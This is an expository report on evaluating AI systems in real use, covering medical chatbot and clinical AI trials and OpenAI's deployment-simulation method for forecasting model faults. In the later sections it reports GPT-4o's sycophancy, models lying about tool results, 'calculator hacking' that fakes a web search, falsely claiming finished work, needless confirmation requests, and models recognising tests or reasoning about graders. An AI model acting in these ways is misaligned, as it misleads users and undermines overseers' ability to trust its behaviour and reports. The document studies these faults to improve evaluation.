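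Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. A chatbot can ask questions too, but the user's next message depends on what it asked. A stored set of messages can't show how people would have replied to a different question, so researchers have to observe people using the system. To learn whether it helped, they also need to compare these users with similar people who didn't use it, and random assignment is the most reliable way to form the two groups.

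### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

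The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot that ran on a different model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants each played the patient in up to two scenarios, and every group supplied 600 responses. In each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming one relevant condition was enough to count as correct.

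When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), so its rate was at most about 48%.

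The chatbots made no detectable difference to how well participants chose where to go for care, which probably matters more for a patient's safety than naming the illness. Only 43% of all responses were correct, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

### Where the correct answers were lost

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
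|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In some conversations, the correct answer never came up. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

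Missing information may not explain the whole drop. In their direct prompt, the researchers asked for all relevant conditions, whereas some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which can be answered without listing conditions.

More answers were lost after the model had given them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, participants used a correct suggestion only about half the time. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the right ones only slightly better than chance.

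Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming relevant conditions when tested without users, but it mentioned one most often in conversations with users. The confidence intervals overlap, so this may be chance. Still, the models' scores without users would not have helped a developer predict which one would do best with users.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. Some scenarios had very few matching questions (tinnitus had six), so noise could have hidden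 a modest correlation, but it is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients. They instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, describe the symptoms in everyday language, and consult one of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, about 1.8 times real participants' best rate. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

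The simulation also did not identify which scenarios people would find hard. A regression slope of 1 would mean that human scores rose by 10 points for every 10-point rise in simulated scores. The slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a moderate relation remains possible. The real participants and the simulated patients both had the full scenario, so the simulated patients presumably passed on more of it or made better use of the replies.

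### Limits and newer models

The participants earned £2.25 each and were not ill. Someone in pain might try harder or panic. A real patient can answer a follow-up question that the scenario doesn't cover, but also has to notice and describe symptoms that the scenario spelled out. Real patients might therefore do better or worse than the participants did.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced the three they tested. This weakens their result on choosing a course of action more than their result on identifying conditions. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so better medical judgement could help directly. They already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could add only about five percentage points. To help users identify conditions much better,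 a newer model would have to draw more information out of them and make its answer clearer.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with human participants and models from 2025 or 2026. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 families on exam-style prompts and on messages phrased as a patient might write them, and concludes that test format affects how often models appear to misjudge urgency. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested whether models, with and without a short instruction, asked key questions first and corrected a patient's unsafe plan. Those skills address the problems in the Oxford transcripts, but both papers score the model's replies and not what a person then does.

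### Mammography screening in Sweden

AI has done better in some trials within real health services. The largest is MASAI, a trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in equal shares to AI-supported or standard screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, in the AI-supported group an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

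The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. It does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval also allows for an 18% increase, though ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses.

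Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses that found 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more detected cancers.

The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the trial's follow-up ended, and others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, so harmless extra findings are a somewhat less likely explanation. For now, there is stronger evidence that AI saves radiologists time than that it improves women's health.

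### Primary care in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to an AI decision support tool. The tool ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Doctors who did not know which group each clinician was in rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made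 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

In the first month the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Clinicians were ignoring many red alerts. Penda found that the tool was often too slow, and that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed near 40% in the other group.

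The doctors rated visits from written notes, so better record-keeping could look like better care, and two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Fewer than 40% of patients answered a follow-up call eight days later. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, which was not a significant difference.

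Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a separate trial that measured patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to an AI group or a control group. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

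After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because patients were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. AI may benefit patients, but this trial did not demonstrate that it does.

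The quality of the notes did improve. Agweyu and colleagues had six Kenyan family physicians review 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the physicians thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Users in the Oxford trial also left much of the good advice unused.

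Better decisions may also have little effect on patients who would have recovered anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own.

### Conditions that separate the trials

| Trial | Source of the input | Who acted on the output | Funding |
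|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | A layperson's messages | The same layperson | Foundations and public research funders, with support from Prolific, the recruitment platform |
| Gommers and colleagues | The mammogram | Radiologists | Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and government |
| Korom and colleagues | A clinician's notes | The same clinician | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis |
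| Agweyu and colleagues | A clinician's notes | The same clinician | Gates Foundation; OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study |

In the Swedish trial, nobody had to describe anything to the AI. Its scores also directed the radiologists' work, so much of the time saved did not depend on anyone accepting its advice. In Kenya, a trained person examined the patient and could collect information that the tool flagged as missing. Michigan Public describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose raised heart rate triggered a yellow alert. The clinical officer listened to his heart and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. By contrast, participants in the Oxford trial had to know which symptoms to report and which suggestion to believe.

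Expertise alone does not ensure that users benefit from AI. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone. Penda's first month also suggests that trained users may gain little from a tool that interrupts them at the wrong time. But Penda improved the software and coached its staff during the same few months, without randomly assigning clinicians to coaching, so the study can't determine which change mattered.

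The trials' results also differ partly because they measured success differently. Korom and colleagues found that AI Consult improved professionals' notes, but they found no significant benefit in whether patients felt better. The Oxford trial measured laypeople's decisions, which did not improve with the tool.

### What randomisation adds and costs

Korom and colleagues' data shows how a randomised control group helps separate a system's effect from other changes that complicate observational hospital studies. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%. The share stayed at 45–50% in the control group, so the fall was probably because the tool had taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes before it flagged them, not because patients were arriving with simpler problems. This also changed the tool's input data, since the notes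 it checked at the end of the study differed from those at the start.

Randomisation doesn't remove every source of error. Penda's clinicians knew whether they had the tool, and colleagues in the same clinic could share what they learned. In the second trial, a configuration mistake briefly gave some control clinicians access. Sharing and accidental access would make the tool look less effective than it was.

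A trial also needs many patients if the outcome is rare. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates without and with the tool, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

$$n\approx 7.8\,D\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. $D$ accounts for the tendency of patients of the same clinician to have similar outcomes, and Agweyu and colleagues assumed a value of 1.5. Before allowing for dropouts, a trial then needs about 6,900 patients in total to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and about 32,000 to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%. For hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer, they estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

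The final MASAI results appeared almost five years after the first woman joined the trial, partly because interval cancers take up to two years to emerge. The Oxford results came out in *Nature Medicine* about 16 months after data collection ended. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the trial, compares the testing that chatbots need with clinical trials of new medicines. But a developer may replace a chatbot's model before the trial results are published, while a medicine's formula stays the same. For this reason, Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

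Repeating a trial can be much quicker than publishing one. Bean and colleagues have released their scenarios and data, so other researchers could run the same protocol with a newer model. The original data collection took less than eight weeks, and payments to the 1,298 participants totalled about £2,900.

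## Comparing language models on test prompts and real conversations

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about a month after GPT-5.1, which left no time between them for a trial like the Oxford one. Developers instead test each new language model on stored prompts. Staff write some of these, other models generate some, and the rest are real messages that earlier models answered badly. These prompts can show that a model is capable of a fault, but they poorly predict how often the fault will occur in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to narrow coverage, the deliberate choice of difficult prompts, and models' ability to recognise tests.

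### Why test prompts do not give rates

OpenAI tests its models on "challenging prompts" taken from real ChatGPT conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Its system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests, warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use. In the appendix by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the challenging prompts on violence and 6.7% of those on sexual content. In ordinary use, violent content appeared in about 14 of every 100,000 replies and sexual content in about 110. The test rates were therefore about 1,200 times the ordinary rate for violence and 60 times the ordinary rate for sexual content, and the tests reversed which fault was more common.

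Importance weights could correct this only if developers knew how likely each kind of conversation was to enter the test set. Nobody knows that probability for prompts chosen because they caused trouble.

A collection of past failures also can't cover faults that no earlier model had. GPT-5.1 introduced one that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The questions that trigger this may look harmless, so a tester would have had no reason to include them. Old prompts can also stop exposing failures that still occur in real use. None of the four models in the study gave an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts on extremism, yet extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

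The remaining problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, or its reasoning that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model may also behave worse, because nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found higher rates of evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. Apollo therefore concluded, as quoted in Transformer, that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

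### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Collecting data from real users does not solve these problems if developers use it badly. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the sycophancy to field data. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably pushed the model towards agreeing. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its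 own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on stored prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions.

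The A/B test used real conversations, but it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that measures their approval. A held-out test has a similar weakness when a shortcut in the training data also works on the test data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

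OpenAI says that the use of ChatGPT had also changed, with people asking for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A chatbot that agrees with everything can do more harm when giving such advice than when answering a coding question. Staff noticed the problem over the weekend after the release, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, which gives no figure for how often the model was sycophantic.

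### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to estimate such figures before release. The method, deployment simulation, reuses conversations that people have already had with an older model:

1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to that point.
2. It removes the old model's reply and everything after it, and the new model writes a reply instead.
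3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, labels each reply for each known fault. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, the same grader labels replies from real use, and the developer compares the two rates.

If 20 of 200,000 replayed conversations end in a hateful reply, for example, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

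Williams and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 faults. Some were disallowed content, such as harassment, and others were misleading conduct, such as inventing a tool's result.

The real conversations are a selected sample, drawn only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and anyone who reached the models through other companies' software or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They also had to exclude conversations with attached files, so a forecast from this sample may not hold for a company that uses the model to read contracts.

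Each replay stops after one reply, so it doesn't capture how a user would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates, possibly because the graders looked only for faults visible in a single reply. A fault that builds up over weeks of conversation, as sycophancy may, could be harder to forecast from single replies.

### Forecasts and outcomes

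Six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much the results varied. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting claims as true despite contrary reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
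| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The strongest evidence for the method is its result on lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. The method did worst on calculator hacking. The simulation forecast a large fall, but the rate rose to 21 times the forecast. The actual rate of emotional reliance was three times the forecast. Emotional reliance is probably one of the tracked faults closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o, so the method might not have given a reliable warning of that problem.

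OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a smaller median error across all the forecasts. It was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 would typically be forecast as 15 or about 7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are a hundred times more common than others and even a rough method would usually rank them correctly.

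Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and challenging prompts predicted whether nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common at each of three releases. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and challenging prompts in 16.

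The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases. Three are the extremism prompts, which always scored zero and so could not predict any change. The other two concern violent wrongdoing. A test's inability to register a change is a real weakness, but there are only five cases, all from one family of models.

The simulation did less well against a much simpler method, which is to assume that the new model will have the same rates as the old one. Suppose the forecast rate of a fault is $p$ and the grader then finds it in $K$ of $N$ replies. The researchers scored each forecast by

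$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right],$$

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was not better, and the test of whether it beat the simple method gave $p=0.66$. This is no evidence of an overall gain. Two common faults nearly cancelled each other out, with a large success on lying about tools and a large failure on claims that contradicted the model's reasoning. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have been roughly level.

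The researchers point out that the simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, though for only three of the other nine. Developers most need to know about large changes. But this comparison favours the simulation, because the first group includes only faults for which assuming no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers also can't know before release which faults belong to that group, so they can't know which forecasts to prefer.

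Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, which made their own method look worse. On rates, the simulation still did better than challenging prompts for six of nine faults ($p=0.047$), but the researchers say readers should not treat this as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

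### Environment and conversation mix

A replay can go wrong because the software around the model differs from the software in real use. A search tool may return different results, for instance, or fail where it would normally work. It can also go wrong because people's conversations with the new model differ from those they had with the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 both on GPT-5.2's conversations and, after release, on GPT-5.4's own. Write $r(5.4)$ for a fault's rate in real use, and $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for its rate when GPT-5.4 replies to conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. Then

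$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the environment error, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same and only the software differs. The second is the error from the conversation mix.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error for any fault would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their system for generating replies and the one ChatGPT uses, which they say they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even if the simulation was unrealistic.

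OpenAI calls this good news, because software problems should be easier to fix than changes in what people ask. That is reasonable for these releases, which were successive versions of similar models. The result could differ for a model that comes with a new tool, since people would start asking for things that the old conversations don't contain. Even for a single model, the rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, but OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in use may not explain all of the variation.

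Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other computers. Recreating those files and computers is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the date of the session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

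A judge model was then shown one real and one simulated ending and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart. The researchers used GPT-5.4 as both simulator and judge, and a more capable judge might detect more of the simulated endings.

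### Whether a model can recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript of its own work came from real use or a test. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade it.

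| Source of transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model covertly works against its developers or users, and tests for reward hacking check whether it games a score instead of doing the task. The detector used to distinguish tests from real conversations relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

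The match between the real and simulated rates is unsurprising because a simulated conversation is real up to the last reply. OpenAI goes further and says that models don't seem able to tell the two apart. However, the rates measure how often the detector labels conversations as tests, not whether models can distinguish real conversations from simulated ones. If the detector labels only exam-like conversations as tests, it will give similar rates for both sources even if some other difference would reveal the simulation.

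Statements in a model's reasoning are also an incomplete measure of whether it is aware of being tested. In several of the scheming tests, the detector labelled every transcript as a test, but the model never mentioned a test in its reasoning. The developer of another model, Beam, makes the same comparison between its safety tests and real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model's silence does not show that it is unaware. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for awareness more directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models distinguished test prompts from real prompts in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7.

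Models distinguished tests from real use less reliably in an outside benchmark than in OpenAI's figures. Li and colleagues, from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, assembled 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models told them apart with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89, whereas a detector that matched OpenAI's figures, flagging nearly every test and only 5.4% of real conversations, would score at least 0.97. The difference probably comes largely from the data, because Li and colleagues included many real coding sessions. In one experiment, models labelled such sessions as tests about half the time. OpenAI's 5.4% applies to ChatGPT conversations, and the rate for agents may be much higher.

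Li and colleagues also found that judges were more likely to classify transcripts as real use if a Claude model had written them than if a GPT or Gemini model had. This complicates replaying conversations. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with a different model's did not remove the effect, because earlier parts of the conversation still carried the original model's style. The effect should matter less for OpenAI, which replayed its own models' conversations, than for an outsider who runs one company's model on conversations from another's. Li and colleagues did not check their method's assumption that a model answers honestly when asked whether it is being tested.

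Realistic data can't remove every cue that a model is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates cues in the environment, such as odd file names, from cues in the task itself. Some of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the files are, and developers have no real conversations of that kind to replay.

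### WildChat and outside checks

Few outsiders can repeat OpenAI's study, because they don't have its users' conversations. The best-known public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish anonymised transcripts. These conversations probably differ from current use in several ways. Volunteers may have avoided sensitive subjects, the models were much weaker than today's, and chatbots did far less work with tools. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used a WildChat sample in which about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were a single greeting.

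Researchers can measure the effect of these differences by replaying both collections with the same new models. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each complete 100,000 WildChat conversations. Their forecasts from this data were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have less of a given fault, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for data that was two to three years old and came from volunteers. WildChat also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations took place long before the model existed.

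The forecasts were much worse for faults that depend on tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll picked out six such faults, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, and found errors about 37 times larger than for the other faults. A few extreme misses probably drive that figure, since the average error across all the misalignment faults, most of which are in this group, was only a factor of 3.6. Larger errors for these faults would be expected given WildChat's provenance. The situations that lead an agent to misreport its work are largely missing from WildChat's conversations, so replaying more of them would not help much.

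Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model meant to mislead. In Williams and colleagues' test, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misalignment faults from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was larger for some faults, and in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Developers may lose some of this advantage, since Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

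OpenAI's researchers studied the company's own models and used another OpenAI model to grade both the forecasts and the outcomes. If the grader misses a certain kind of harassment both before and after release, the forecast and observed rates can agree while both are too low. An outside team with access to a sample of the conversations could check the labels by hand, but OpenAI has published only aggregate figures.

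Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. They caution that both rankings may reflect general quality more than behaviour in dangerous situations, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with a different judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

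It is also unclear whether WildChat predicts real use as well for other companies' models, because all of its conversations began with ChatGPT models. Only those companies have the private conversations needed to find out, and Williams and colleagues have asked them to run the comparison.

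## Testing a system before release

OpenAI could replay 1.3 million real conversations because its earlier models already had users. A hospital about to install its first triage tool, or a company with a new app for diagnosing leaf diseases, has no such archive. It can still start with easy checks on paper and work up to a limited release. Each step is meant to reveal failures that the earlier ones can't.

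| Step | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended conditions of use | Uses that nobody designed the system for | Whether the system works |
| Compare them with provenance records | Known gaps in the development data | Gaps that the records don't mention |
| Split the data by site, device and time | Reliance on one hospital, camera or period | Shortcuts common to all the data |
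| Validate externally | Reliance on the developers' own sources | Differences between stored and live data |
| Run a silent trial | Faults in the live data feed, surprises in the mix of cases | How people react to the output |
| Release in stages | Common problems in how people use the output | Rare failures and later changes |

### Conditions of use and the records

A statement of intended use helps only if a test could show that the system falls short of it. "Diagnoses cassava disease" is too vague to test this way. A testable version is "diagnoses cassava disease in photographs that Tanzanian farmers take in daylight with their own phones, in any season", because it specifies a population, an instrument, a place and a time that developers can look for in their data. The statement should also say who will act on the output and how many errors they can tolerate. *Accelerating health system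 innovation* reports that developers at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation work with clinical experts to choose outcome measures before they build a model, and set targets for improvement over standard practice. When they later evaluate the model, they also measure the workload it creates, such as the number of alerts per shift and the time needed to assess each one. *Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) points out that teams that wait to set targets tend to settle for whatever their model already achieves.

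Developers then compare the statement with the provenance records. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, and concludes that it will not be accurate in such weather. That is a little too strong, since the model might still be accurate, but no test on the existing data could show that it is. The developers can collect winter data or restrict the system to warmer weather until they have some. If the records don't mention the weather, it is safest to assume that the data includes no winter conditions.

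### Splitting the data

A random split puts images from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so a model can raise its test score by recognising the hospital. Developers can instead hold out whole groups. With data from five hospitals, they train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test set once. The spread of the five scores gives an early idea of how much performance varies between sites. The same procedure works for cameras or scanners. To account for changes over time, developers should train on earlier records and test on later ones, because a system in use never has data from the future. In any split, all of a patient's records should be in the same set.

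Scores from grouped splits are usually lower than those from random splits, and five hospitals are still a small sample. Developers often train the final model on data from all five hospitals afterwards. This is sensible, but it means that nobody has tested that exact model on a new site.

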